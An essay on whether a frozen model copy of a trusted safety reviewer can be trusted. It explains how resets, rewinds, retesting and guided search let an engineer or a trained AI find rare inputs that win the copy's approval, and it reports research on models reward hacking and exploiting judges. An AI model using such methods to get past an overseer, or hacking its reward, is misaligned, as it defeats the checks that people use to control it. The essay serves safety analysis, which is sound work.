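# Searching for manipulative inputs against a resettable imitation of a trusted person

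## What a frozen imitation of a person is, and why it might be trusted

A frozen imitation of a person is a machine-learning model that responds to questions and documents as that person would, and whose parameters and starting state stay fixed so that every run can begin from the same point. Several proposals in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, put such a model in a position of trust, on the grounds that a perfect copy of a trustworthy person's behaviour must be as trustworthy as the person. But anyone who controls the copy can reset it and try new messages without limit, and can therefore search for a rare one that sways it. Nobody can do this with the person herself, because she remembers earlier attempts.

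Suppose an AI laboratory employs a careful safety researcher to review requests. Engineers and some of the laboratory's own AI agents ask her for permission to start a training run, give an agent access to the internet or release a model. She approves or rejects each request and gives her reasons. Soon she receives more requests than she has time to review, so the laboratory trains a model on her past reviews and correspondence until its verdicts match hers, and then lets the model decide. The researcher is the original and the model is the copy.

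A laboratory might want such a reviewer because AI systems could soon produce more safety research than people can check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes automating alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, as a leading proposal for dealing with very advanced AI. The paper also warns that this research contains many "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The flaws in a copy of a respected colleague would at least be familiar. The essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* discusses the fear that current training methods will produce systems with strange, inhuman drives that happened to earn reward during training. A model that behaves like someone the laboratory has known for years seems to avoid that problem, although it will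 also repeat her mistakes.

### Imitation learning

In imitation learning, a learner watches a demonstrator and tries to act as the demonstrator would. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, treat both parties as policies, meaning rules that assign a probability to each possible action given everything that has happened so far. Probabilities come in because people are not perfectly consistent. If the researcher would approve a certain borderline request seven times in ten, supposing that someone could ask her afresh each time, then a good copy should also approve it seven times in ten. Distributional equivalence is the name for a perfect match of this sort. For every input $x$ and every response $y$,

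$$P_{\text{copy}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{original}}(y \mid x).$$

Real models only approximate this. When it is uncertain, the learner that Cohen and colleagues designed may defer to the demonstrator. It has many candidate models of her and weights each one by how well it has predicted her choices. At each step, it takes the candidates with the most weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If one of these candidates gives approval a probability of 0.9 and rejection 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the learner approves with probability 0.6, rejects with probability 0.1, and defers to the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.3.

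In a toy test, the demonstrator was an imaginary travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients. A client would leave once it became clear that the choices did not follow their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the learner consulted the agent about 487 times per run, and no client left.

### Saved states, resets and rewinds

A model's next output depends on its parameters, which are the numbers set during training, and on its current state, which includes the instructions and messages it has received so far. Both are computer data, so the laboratory can save them as a snapshot and load it later. Resetting the copy returns it to its starting state, for example when it has received the laboratory's rules but not yet a proposal. Rewinding it returns it to a saved point within a conversation.

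An engineer might submit a proposal to the copy, answer its objection about weak monitoring badly, and have the proposal rejected. He can then reset the copy and submit a new version that addresses monitoring from the start, or rewind it to just after the objection and try a better answer. Either way, the copy has no record of the failed attempt.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who proposed several ways of building AI systems out of copies of a person, described this feature by calling agents immutable, a programming term for data that can't be changed after it is created. When agent A answers a question, A stays the same, and the exchange creates a second agent, A′, which remembers the question and the reply. The next question can go to either agent, so rewinding just means addressing A again. Asking A ten different questions creates ten new agents, none of which knows about the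 other nine.

Christiano wanted immutability because it makes a large computation easier to organise. Immutability also makes it easy to compare ten wordings of the same request under identical conditions. The real researcher would recognise the third or fourth wording as another attempt at the same thing, and she might grow suspicious and warn her colleagues.

Formal work on imitation learning has mostly studied a different kind of restart, in which, as Cohen and colleagues explain, the environment starts over and the learner keeps what it has learned. For example, a driving program gets a new car after every crash. Their paper studies settings that never restart, such as the work of a sales representative who emails clients and cannot reboot a relationship that has gone wrong. When a frozen imitation is reset, the copy starts over instead of the environment, and the people and programs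 that write to it keep everything they have learned.

### The equivalence argument

The case for trusting the copy runs as follows.

1. The laboratory has good grounds to trust the researcher as a reviewer of proposals.
2. The copy responds to every input exactly as she would, with the same probabilities.
3. Whether a reviewer deserves trust depends only on how the reviewer responds.
4. The laboratory therefore has equally good grounds to trust the copy.

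People in the field have taken versions of this argument seriously. The online post *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* describes a developer that trains a system to simulate particular members of its safety team. The simulated researchers do the equivalent of several years of work and then advise the developer on whether to hand further safety research over to AI. The post argues that if the simulations are faithful, the developer should follow their advice, because the real researchers would have reached the same conclusion. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues more broadly that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and rebuts six published arguments to the contrary.

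Much of the dispute has been about whether training would yield a faithful copy. Most of the arguments that Cohen and Hutter answer concern the possibility that a subroutine inside the trained model would pursue its own ends. In the discussion under *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such plans, doubted that anyone could train a system to simulate him successfully without the system becoming dangerous. The equivalence argument also covers only a model that does nothing but imitate. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that training an agent for reward while keeping it close to a model that predicts a trusted policy is not a reliable safeguard.

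Even a perfect copy leaves a gap in the argument, though, and the gap lies in how the laboratory came to trust the researcher. It watched her handle the proposals that ordinary working life supplied. Most came from colleagues acting in good faith, and the worst pressure she faced was probably a deadline. Write $D(x)$ for how often ordinary life supplies an input $x$, and $p(x)$ for the probability that she responds to it badly. Her track record is evidence about an average,

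$$\sum_x D(x)\,p(x).$$

This average can be tiny even if $p(x)$ equals 1 for some inputs, as long as those inputs are rare enough. For example, a message that would always lead her to approve a dangerous request might make up one in a billion of the messages she could expect to receive. It would add only one billionth to her failure rate, and she would almost certainly never receive it during her career. The copy has exactly the same $p(x)$, by the definition of distributional equivalence, but its inputs are no longer drawn from $D(x)$. Whoever has access to the copy chooses them, and that person may be looking for the one message in a billion, retrying as often as needed.

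The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a comment describing a human being as safe only in the sense of "having passed certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs". Untested inputs can arise even without an adversary. For example, nobody has data on how a given person would behave after suddenly gaining power over everyone else, so a copy's fidelity to her offers little reassurance about that situation.

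The best formal support for the equivalence argument does not cover resets either. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is roughly that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge the whole time, its probability with the imitator in charge has an upper bound. The theorem compares two continuous histories, and nobody resets the demonstrator in either one. The real researcher could never have a thousand conversations that each start from her state on the same morning, so we can't infer how often a copy would fail under repeated resets from how rarely she would fail in one continuous history.

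Their learner's ability to ask for help does not prevent manipulation either. It asks when its candidate models of the demonstrator disagree, so it does not ask if they all correctly predict that a certain message would sway her.

One reason to trust a frozen imitation of a person is that people reason tolerably well in circumstances very different from those in which their minds evolved. A careful reviewer who notices that a proposal has confused her can stop, refuse to decide and consult a colleague, and a faithful copy would do the same. People are also fairly hard to exploit reliably, at least for other people. But some of that resistance comes from memory and time to reflect, and resetting the copy erases whatever it might have learned from earlier attempts.

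### HCH, amplification and distillation

A single copy of the researcher is no better at the job than she is, so Christiano and others proposed combining many copies. Their proposal depends on the equivalence argument.

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is Christiano's name for an idealised arrangement in which a person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers further questions exactly as she would. The imitated person has the same kind of machine to help her, and so on without end. For example, a researcher asked whether a new model is safe to release might ask the machine whether the test results support the developers' main claim. The imitated researcher might then ask her own machine whether the sample was large enough. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes the result as a massive tree of humans consulting one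 another. He thinks that whether the tree would act as its designers want depends heavily on which humans are in it and what policy they follow.

Amplification is the finite, practical version. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) let a human expert H call on several copies of the current model X. H receives a question, puts a subquestion to X, reads the reply, repeats this a fixed number of times and then writes the final answer. In their example, which suits the laboratory well, H is asked about the largest risks in carrying out a hundred-page design document, and can look at small parts as needed and leave the rest to the copies. A similar example in the discussion under *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* has copies of a researcher who have each worked for three months jointly build a copy that can do six months' work,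 which then helps to build one that can do twelve. One commenter objected that some problems need a long chain of steps that can't be split among parallel workers, and claimed that the research organisation Ought had tried roughly this approach and failed. The post's author replied that the example was only an illustration and that he did not expect safety to scale efficiently that way.

Distillation turns the slow group back into one fast model. In Christiano and colleagues' scheme, X starts by answering at random and learns from the question-and-answer pairs the group produces. Suppose the researcher and her copies spend an hour on each of several thousand proposals. Distillation trains a model to give the group's verdict on a new proposal at once, without the intermediate questions. That model then serves as the assistant in the next round of amplification, so the group improves and X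 learns from its better answers. To save the expert time, they also train a second model, H′, to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the replies, and most of the training data comes from H′. The process therefore uses an imitation of the person even while the person is still available.

The evidence that this works comes from five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human expert. The model X learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, but the experiments don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks, as the paper acknowledges. Hubinger notes that repeated amplification and imitation would reach HCH itself only with unlimited data, model size and training time.

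Every copy in such a group imitates the same person, so an input that sways one will tend to sway the others if they receive it in the same state. Christiano hoped that a suitable arrangement of copies could still make such inputs much harder to find, an aim he called security amplification.

### Manipulation and legitimate persuasion

A reviewer must be able to change her verdict to be useful to the laboratory, so a changed verdict does not by itself make an input bad. If the copy rejects a proposal for lack of monitoring, and the engineer then supplies genuine logs showing that the monitoring exists, the copy should approve. The engineer has persuaded it legitimately. If he instead wins approval with a veiled threat, or with an odd string of words that happens to work, he has manipulated it. An input is bad if the copy reliably responds to it in a way that the original's principals, the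 people on whose behalf she acts, would reject.

Christiano suggested a test based on how an argument convinces its audience. A person's evaluation of an argument has gone wrong if, once she fully understood how she came to be convinced, she would not think that she should have been. The logs pass this test because the researcher can learn exactly why they changed her mind and remain content with the change. The threat fails because she would not accept "I was frightened" as a reason to approve a training run.

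The correctness of her verdict alone doesn't show whether she was manipulated, because she may reach a correct verdict through flattery or a wrong one from honest evidence.

The test is hardest to apply to a long argument with a subtle error that she is not equipped to find. She might review her reasoning, find nothing wrong and endorse the conclusion, because she would be checking the argument with the same judgement it had misled. It is also unclear how far such a case counts as manipulation, particularly if the argument's author believed all of it.

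The laboratory cannot solve this problem by shielding the copy from outside arguments, because the copy's job is to weigh arguments and evidence. Someone searching for a way past the copy has a simpler task than the laboratory, since he only needs to check whether the copy approved, and a program can do that automatically after every attempt. The laboratory has to establish whether the copy approved for reasons the researcher would stand by.

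## How unlimited retries turn a rare weakness into a usable one

An engineer who wants the copy to approve a dangerous training run can use a short program to ask repeatedly. The program sends the copy one version of his request, records the verdict, resets the copy and tries another version until it gets an approval. Each verdict is one the researcher might have given on first reading the same words, but the engineer can still get an approval this way that he would almost certainly never get from her.

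### A one-in-a-million message

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the messages the copy would ordinarily receive are bad inputs, and that the program draws its candidates independently from the same ordinary supply. Each candidate is harmless with probability $1-p$, so $n$ candidates are all harmless with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that they include at least one bad input is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

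If one message in a million is bad, a hundred tries have a 0.01% chance of finding one. A million tries raise the chance to 63%, and three million to 95%. A reviewer who handles six requests an hour, eight hours a day, gets through about 12,000 a year, so a million would take more than 80 years. But a laboratory can run thousands of instances of the copy at once.

The formula also shows how little a good record rules out. Suppose she has handled 10,000 requests without a serious mistake. If three requests in every 10,000 were bad inputs, she would still have a clean record about one time in twenty, so her record is only moderate evidence against that rate. It is almost no evidence on whether the true rate is one in a million or one in a trillion. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) makes the same point about testing AI systems. When a behaviour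 has a probability well below $1/n$, a test with $n$ random inputs will almost always miss it, whether the probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. Someone with a trillion tries would get about a hundred successes at the first probability and almost certainly none at the second.

### How far a search can raise the failure rate

Most searches are choosier than this program. The engineer might generate many versions of his request, rank them by how persuasive they look and submit only the best. To see how much this can help him, write $S(x)$ for the probability that the search delivers message $x$, and keep $D(x)$ for how often ordinary life supplies it and $p(x)$ for the probability that the copy responds to it badly. Suppose that the search makes no message more than $2^k$ times as likely as usual, so that $S(x)\le 2^k D(x)$ for every $x$. Multiplying both sides by $p(x)$ and adding up over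 all messages gives

$$\sum_x S(x)\,p(x)\;\le\;2^k\sum_x D(x)\,p(x).$$

The sum on the right is the researcher's ordinary failure rate. The search can multiply this rate by at most $2^k$, where $k$ is the selection pressure in bits. If her ordinary failure rate is one in a billion, a search with 10 bits of selection pressure can raise it to at most about one in a million, and one with 20 bits to about one in a thousand. At 30 bits the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the failure rate.

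Picking one message out of $n$ independent candidates can make any given message at most $n$ times as likely as it is in a single draw, whatever rule is used to pick. This is because message $x$ can only be picked if it is among the candidates, and the chance of that is at most $nD(x)$, where $D(x)$ is its probability in a single draw. Measured in bits, the increase is at most $\log_2 n$, or about 20 bits for a million candidates. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probabilities for picking the highest-ranked candidate, a procedure developers use to choose among several answers from a language model. Its result implies that if the top-ranked answer has probability $\varepsilon$ in a single draw, picking the best of $n$ returns it with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $n\varepsilon$.

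The general bound comes from work on quantilizers, the name Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave to AI agents that pursue a goal less than wholeheartedly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced her idea with the example of an AI system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions a person might take by how well they serve the goal, then picks at random from, say, the top 10%. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's result that an agent picking from the top fraction $q$ takes no action more than $1/q$ times as often as the person would. Picking from the top 10% therefore increases any hidden harm at most tenfold. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random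 pick is very likely safe, but optimising as hard as possible might mean choosing only from bad apples.

Carey tried quantilizers on three simple games in which the program's score only partly matched what the designer wanted. Programs that maximised the score exploited the mismatch in all three, for example by trapping a pinball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better than these programs by the designer's real standard, although plain imitation did better still in two of the games.

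The bound needs a cap on every single message, and AI developers commonly limit only an average. Their usual measure of how far a system has moved from its starting behaviour, the KL divergence, averages the shift over everything the system produces. Suppose that a process delivers ordinary messages 99% of the time and, in the remaining 1%, one particular message that ordinary life supplies one time in a billion. That message is now ten million times as common as before. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give an approximation for the average shift in such a mixture. If the message's probability rises from $q$ to $\alpha$, the shift is about

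$$\alpha\log_2\frac{\alpha}{q}=0.01\times\log_2 10^{7}\approx 0.23\text{ bits}.$$

Capping the average at one bit would not have prevented this. If the message always sways the copy, the failure rate rises from perhaps one in a billion to one in a hundred.

If a search learns from each reply and adjusts the next message, the number of tries it needs can also stop depending on the number of bits. Wu and Hilton studied guided search on small language models with one, two or four layers. Using about four billion random inputs, they identified output words that came up between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to produce these words reliably. Methods that used the model's internal gradients to push the inputs towards the target word gave better estimates of how rare it was. However, Parulekar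 and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that guided search often finds no input that produces the rarest words.

A guided search can also find inputs that no feasible number of random retries would produce. Kwa and colleagues used gradients to look for text that would score highly with a reward model, a program that rates the quality of answers. They found a string of 133 tokens (words or parts of words) that an ordinary chat model would write with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$, or one in $2^{1933}$. The gain in score was small, so an unlikely input is not necessarily a powerful one.

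### What rewinding adds

Some manipulation takes several messages. Suppose the engineer plans to persuade the copy in six steps. He first gets it to agree that the deadline is real, then that the standard test doesn't suit this model, and so on until it approves. At each step, a new wording succeeds one time in ten.

If he can only reset the copy, every failure sends him back to the beginning. All six steps have to succeed in a row, which happens with probability $(1/10)^6$, so he needs about a million conversations on average. If he can rewind to just before the step that failed, he keeps the steps that have already succeeded. Each step then takes ten attempts on average, and all six take about 60. A little over 100 attempts give him a 95% chance of finishing. Without rewinding, he would need three million conversations for the same chance.

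A plan of $m$ steps that each succeed with probability $s$ takes about $s^{-m}$ conversations without rewinding and $m/s$ attempts with it. If $s = 0.1$, a twelve-step plan would need a trillion conversations without rewinding or 120 attempts with it. Making the copy harder to persuade by adding steps to the argument therefore protects well against someone who must start over, but poorly against someone who can rewind.

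Statisticians have used the same idea since the 1950s to study rare events in simulations, under the name of splitting. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) describes how the method divides a rare event into a chain of conditional steps, each much easier to achieve than the whole. For the engineer's plan, with $A_i$ meaning that the copy has accepted step $i$,

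$$\Pr(\text{approval})=\Pr(A_1)\,\Pr(A_2\mid A_1)\cdots\Pr(A_6\mid A_5).$$

The simulation keeps the runs that reach one level, copies them and continues from there. Estimating a probability $p$ of one in a billion with a relative error of 10% would take about 100 billion direct simulations. With splitting, the relative error is roughly $\sqrt{-\ln p/n}$ for $n$ parallel runs, according to *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014), so about 2,100 repeatedly branching runs achieve the same precision. The engineer's task is easier than the statistician's, since he only has to reach the last level once and doesn't need to know how probable that was.

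The figure of 60 rests on two assumptions, that the steps are independent and that he can see which step failed.

The steps are independent if the way he wins one doesn't affect his chances at the next, but in a real conversation it might. For example, he could get past step three with a remark so pushy that the copy will never accept step four. Suppose that only one in five successes at step three leaves step four open, and that he tries step four 30 times before he gives up and rewinds further. The plan then takes about 230 attempts instead of 60. Without rewinding, it would take five million conversations, because most of the runs that got past step three could not succeed. Dependence between steps makes rewinding less efficient, but only severe dependence would remove its advantage.

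Seeing where an attempt fails matters more than being able to reset the copy. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) describes an algorithm that relies on easily identified intermediate states and stops a run when it misses one. Parulekar and Liu's method for language models likewise needs a score for how close the model's internal state is to producing the target word, so that the program can discard the worst candidates at each level and copy the rest. Resetting the copy doesn't provide such a score. If the copy gave only a final yes or no, the engineer couldn't tell whether the attempt failed at step two or step five, and would again need a million conversations.

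The laboratory's copy gives reasons for its verdicts, as the researcher does. From a reply such as "I accept that the deadline is real, but the standard test still applies", a dishonest engineer learns which claim the copy has accepted and which objection remains. The laboratory wants these reasons to check the copy's judgement, and it can't easily give them to honest engineers while hiding them from a dishonest one.

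### Reusable messages and lucky branches

So far we have treated all successes alike, but a copy can fail once in a million messages in two quite different ways. One message in a million might sway it every time. Or every message might have a one-in-a-million chance of swaying it, because the researcher very occasionally has a reckless moment unrelated to what she is reading, and a faithful copy has such moments equally often.

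A million tries produce an approval with the same probability, 63%, under both explanations. The engineer can tell them apart by resetting the copy and sending the winning message again. If the message itself swayed the copy, he can reuse it whenever he likes, which makes the weakness a security failure. If the copy was reckless by chance on that try, the message is no more likely to work again than any other, and the weakness is a reliability failure.

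Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured this difference directly. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and estimate it by sending the same query many times. If $n$ queries have elicitation probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ and each gets one response, the chance of at least one failure is

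$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

Many queries had a small but nonzero chance of succeeding, often under 1%. Even a query that the model usually refused could draw out useful instructions if someone sent it often enough. Real models therefore seem to lie between the two extremes, and success depends both on luck in the sampling and on a few messages that are much more effective than the rest.

A laboratory can use a test in which nothing went wrong to estimate the risk from many more queries. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries asking for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They found that the highest probability of any single query eliciting the instructions grew in a regular way with the number of queries. From 900 queries, they predicted this probability for the most effective of 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. The method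 assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that people do not adapt their queries to the replies. It would therefore probably underestimate the chance of success for an engineer who reads the copy's reasons, rewinds it and tries again.

One lucky branch is enough when a single output can cause all the harm. If the laboratory's systems start the training run as soon as the copy approves it, the engineer needs only one approval, even if the same request would fail tomorrow. Similarly, someone seeking instructions for making a poison gas needs to obtain them only once. A lucky branch is useless if the laboratory asks a fresh run of the copy to confirm each approval before acting on it. It is also useless to anyone who wants to send the message to the researcher herself.

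Rewinding complicates this, because a searcher can save a lucky branch. Suppose the engineer's six messages succeeded mainly through luck in the sampling. They would almost always fail if he sent them again from the beginning. But he still has the saved state in which the copy has accepted all six claims, and he can continue the conversation from there as often as he wants.

A laboratory could remove the randomness by making the copy always give its most probable response, as Wu and Hilton did with their models. Any message that succeeded once would then succeed every time, at least from the same starting state. The copy would also stop matching the researcher's probabilities. It would always approve a borderline request that she would approve seven times in ten.

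### Telling attacks from accidents

Someone who wants a reusable message has to distinguish it from messages that succeeded by chance. Suppose he sends the copy 10,000 candidates once each. One of them always works, and each of the others has a 1% chance of getting an approval by accident. He should expect about 100 accidental approvals along with the real one, so any particular success has only about a 1% chance of being the attack he wants.

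He can fix this by retesting. If he resets the copy and resends the 101 successful messages, about one accident will succeed again along with the attack. After a third round, an accident will remain only about one time in a hundred. The two extra rounds take only a little over 100 messages on top of the original 10,000. Even with a million candidates and the same 1% accident rate, about one accident would be left after three rounds, and a fourth would usually remove it.

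A real attack may not work every time, so discarding messages at their first failure could lose it. Suppose the attack works 80% of the time. The attacker can send each of the 101 surviving messages ten more times and keep those that succeed at least five times, which takes about 1,000 messages. The real attack has an over 99% chance of passing this test, while a message that first succeeded by accident has about a one in 40 million chance. The real attack also had a one in five chance of failing in the first round, but the attacker could repeat that round too.

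Retesting works only because the copy doesn't remember earlier rounds. If the engineer sent the researcher the same odd request ten times, her verdicts would not be independent. She might stick to her first answer to be consistent, or ask him why he kept sending the request.

A laboratory can use the same procedure, with the same ability to reset, to find weaknesses before anyone else does. Retesting separates consistent effects from accidents, but honest evidence also has a consistent effect. Genuine monitoring logs, for example, will win approval in every round, so a message that passes all the tests might be an attack or simply a good argument.

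### What protects the researcher

The researcher has the same bad inputs as her copy, but the engineer could not run his program on her. She would remember his failed attempts, and she would grow more suspicious with each of them. A simple model shows how much this changes. Suppose that his first attempt at a persuasive step has a 10% chance of success and that each failure halves the chance of the next one, so that it falls to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The chance that he ever succeeds is

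$$1-(1-0.1)(1-0.05)(1-0.025)\cdots\approx 19\%,$$

however long he continues. Against a copy that he resets after every attempt, the chance stays at 10% each time and he is bound to succeed eventually. For the six-step plan, his chance against her would be about one in 23,000, even if every success put her completely at ease again. Against the copy, six steps take about 60 attempts.

The halving is only an illustration, and some people wear down instead. A tired reviewer may give in to the tenth request because she wants the requests to stop. Resetting the copy protects it from this fatigue, because it meets each request as if it were the first. The reviewer's memory protects her only to the extent that it makes her more careful.

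She can also take a proposal that troubles her to a colleague with different blind spots. Suppose one request in a thousand would fool her, one in a thousand would fool him, and their weaknesses are unrelated. Then only one request in a million would fool both. Running the copy a second time adds no such protection against a bad input, because its weaknesses are exactly the same. The copy may well reply that it would like to consult someone, as she would, but the engineer can discard that reply and try again.

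Finally, each attempt to manipulate her takes up her time and the engineer's, and he may lose his job if she reports him. Let $c$ be the chance that a failed attempt ends his access to her. The chance that he ever succeeds is then approximately $p/(p+c)$. If one message in a million would sway her and one failed attempt in a hundred leads to his dismissal, he has about one chance in 10,000 of succeeding, even if he keeps trying until he is dismissed. With the copy, if nobody checks the logs, $c$ is zero and he will eventually succeed.

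None of these protections is part of how she responds to a single message, which is all that distributional equivalence compares. Her safety over the years depends on the connection between one attempt and the next, which a reset removes. A laboratory could restore some of that connection around the copy, for instance by limiting the number of queries or keeping a record of them.

### What a reset does not supply

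Unlimited retries don't guarantee success, because the engineer still needs a source of candidates that includes messages that sway the copy often enough for him to find one. If only one message in $10^{30}$ would work, a trillion random tries have a $10^{-18}$ chance of finding one, so he would need a guided search or a much better idea of what to look for. There may also be no message that reliably sways this researcher into approving this run.

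He also needs to know which answer he wants. This is easy when the aim is a yes, but harder when the copy gives advice. If he wants it to recommend the less reliable of two safety tests, he has to know which one that is, and he may not if the question is hard enough for the laboratory to need the copy's opinion. Resetting the copy 10,000 times will show him how to get either recommendation, but not which one would do harm. A program that keeps whatever earns approval doesn't need this knowledge, because it will collect both sound and manipulative arguments.

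## Where the search comes from

The engineer searched because he wanted a particular approval. If nobody with access to the copy wants anything like that, its bad inputs may not matter much. A message that comes up once in a billion times in ordinary life stays that rare unless something makes it more common. David Udell, who wrote about this problem as a doctoral student in philosophy, compared it to choosing library books. Someone who picks books at random might find one that converts her to a new ideology, but the same number of books is much more likely to convert her if an adversary recommends them.

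The pessimist in the dialogue *And all the shoggoths merely players* also describes the danger as conditional. He claims that trained models respond oddly to inputs that are ordinary for the model but strange to people, and that these responses become deadly when a powerful AI optimises over them. His opponent replies that this is an empirical claim about how brittle such models are. On the pessimist's own account, though, the harm depends on the optimising.

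FAR AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, has subjectively rated how strong the incentive to search would be under several proposals. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers a main AI system that developers train or check using a second system, the helper.

| Proposal | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Main system's incentive to do so | Risk |
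|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned model of what people prefer | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between AIs | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Repeated amplification and distillation of an imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation learning creates little incentive to search for manipulative inputs because training only rewards matching the demonstrations. The nearest thing to cheating would be overfitting to them, which does relatively little harm.

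But this low rating applies to how a developer makes the copy, and the search might begin only once the copy is finished. If the laboratory uses the copy to score another AI's proposals, the copy takes the place of the learned preference model in the first row, where the incentive is high.

### People with queries and people with the weights

FAR AI distinguishes three levels of access to a helper. With black-box access, an attacker has only a general idea of how the helper might evaluate things. Gray-box access also lets him send it queries, and white-box access gives him its weights and source code.

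The engineer has gray-box access. He is looking for a verdict he chose in advance. He can reset or rewind the copy only as far as the laboratory's software allows. The laboratory can count and read his queries, and it can dismiss him.

Someone who has stolen the weights can avoid all of this. He can run the copy on his own computers, save its state after every word and use its gradients to guide the search. When he has found a message that works, he sends it to the laboratory's copy once, so the laboratory records only one request. Even black-box access can be dangerous, since researchers have carried out many successful attacks on systems they could not query first.

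The objection that nobody is searching therefore depends on who has access. A reader of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, an essay arguing that alignment is easier than Yudkowsky claims, made a similar complaint, saying he thought its arguments assumed that the people making the AI were aiming for alignment. A commenter on Udell's argument asked more specifically what would happen if a rival's AI searched for a message that looked innocent but led the copies in HCH to produce a harmful question among themselves. Udell replied that he had been picturing a world in which no such adversary yet had access to HCH. That assumption may be reasonable for a research tool in a locked room, but it is a poor one for a reviewer that receives requests from the laboratory's engineers and AI agents all day.

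### An AI trained to win the copy's approval

Christiano had a more ambitious use for copies than answering requests, which was to score the candidates in a very large search. A search through millions of plans, or through the many possible versions of an AI that training explores, can find solutions that no person would have thought of. A powerful AI is a poor choice of scorer if nobody has established what it is aiming for. A copy of the researcher is weaker, but it has her standards and the laboratory can consult it millions of times. Christiano considered a weak but aligned scorer one of the most plausible ways to get the benefits of extensive search safely, if someone could first make its bad inputs much harder to find.

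He added this condition because a search keeps whatever scores highest. Suppose one candidate plan in a million contains an argument that gets the top score from the copy regardless of the plan's merits. If the search includes such a plan, that plan will beat or tie every good one. When the laboratory searches more widely to find better plans, it also makes a bad winner more likely.

Training an AI on the copy's scores makes this worse, because the AI learns from each batch. It has gray-box access, meaning that it receives a score for each proposal and perhaps the copy's reasons. After a million proposals, its parameters reflect a great deal about what the copy likes, while the copy is reset to the same state before each one. The AI is in the engineer's position but has far more attempts, and nobody involved needs to have bad intentions. The post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated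 and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes what this could mean for a laboratory like ours. AIs doing alignment research might favour solutions that look promising over ones that work, and might hide this because getting caught would reduce their reward.

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes language models that learned from examples of exploits, such as taking advantage of tests that check too little. The researchers then gave them tasks with 13 kinds of exploit that had not appeared in those examples. When told to look for exploits, two of the models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Learning to exploit some flaws can therefore help a model find others, although models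 differ in how often they use them unprompted.

These flaws were in the tasks and their tests, and a copy of a careful researcher might be harder to fool. Some human judges seem robust. For instance, it is hard to get a bad paper into a leading machine-learning conference. But a training run can submit millions of proposals, far more than the few papers an author can submit in a year.

Experience with learned judges is less encouraging. The Chinese company DeepSeek did not use learned scoring models to train R1-Zero, its 2025 reasoning model, because it found that they may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Optimising mathematical reasoning too hard against a language model's ratings can also reduce the share of reasoning that is correct. A copy of the researcher would also be a learned judge, however well it matched her on ordinary proposals.

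One way to reduce the pressure is to limit what the AI can gain by planning ahead. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner of Google DeepMind discusses Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which rewards each action based on whether a person thinks it is generally a good one, not on what it leads to later. The first step of a six-step persuasion would then get no reward from an approval at step six, so the AI would be less likely to learn the sequence. It could still learn to write a single message that wins approval on its own.

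### A training process that finds exploits by accident

An overseer that is smarter than an AI and can see some of its reasoning might notice the AI planning an attack. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to online discussions of AI safety, pointed out that the AI may not have a plan. It might be thinking about something unrelated that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement. Training would have strengthened this habit because earlier versions of the AI that thought this way received high rewards.

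Suppose the laboratory's research AI occasionally opens a proposal with a sombre paragraph about past accidents. Suppose also that the copy, like the researcher, finds such paragraphs so reassuring that it always approves proposals that have one, and that it approves half of all others. After each round, the laboratory trains the AI to write more like the approved proposals, which doubles the odds of the paragraph appearing. If the paragraph starts out in one proposal in a million, it will appear in about half of them after 20 rounds, without the AI ever having to consider whether it is misleading anyone.

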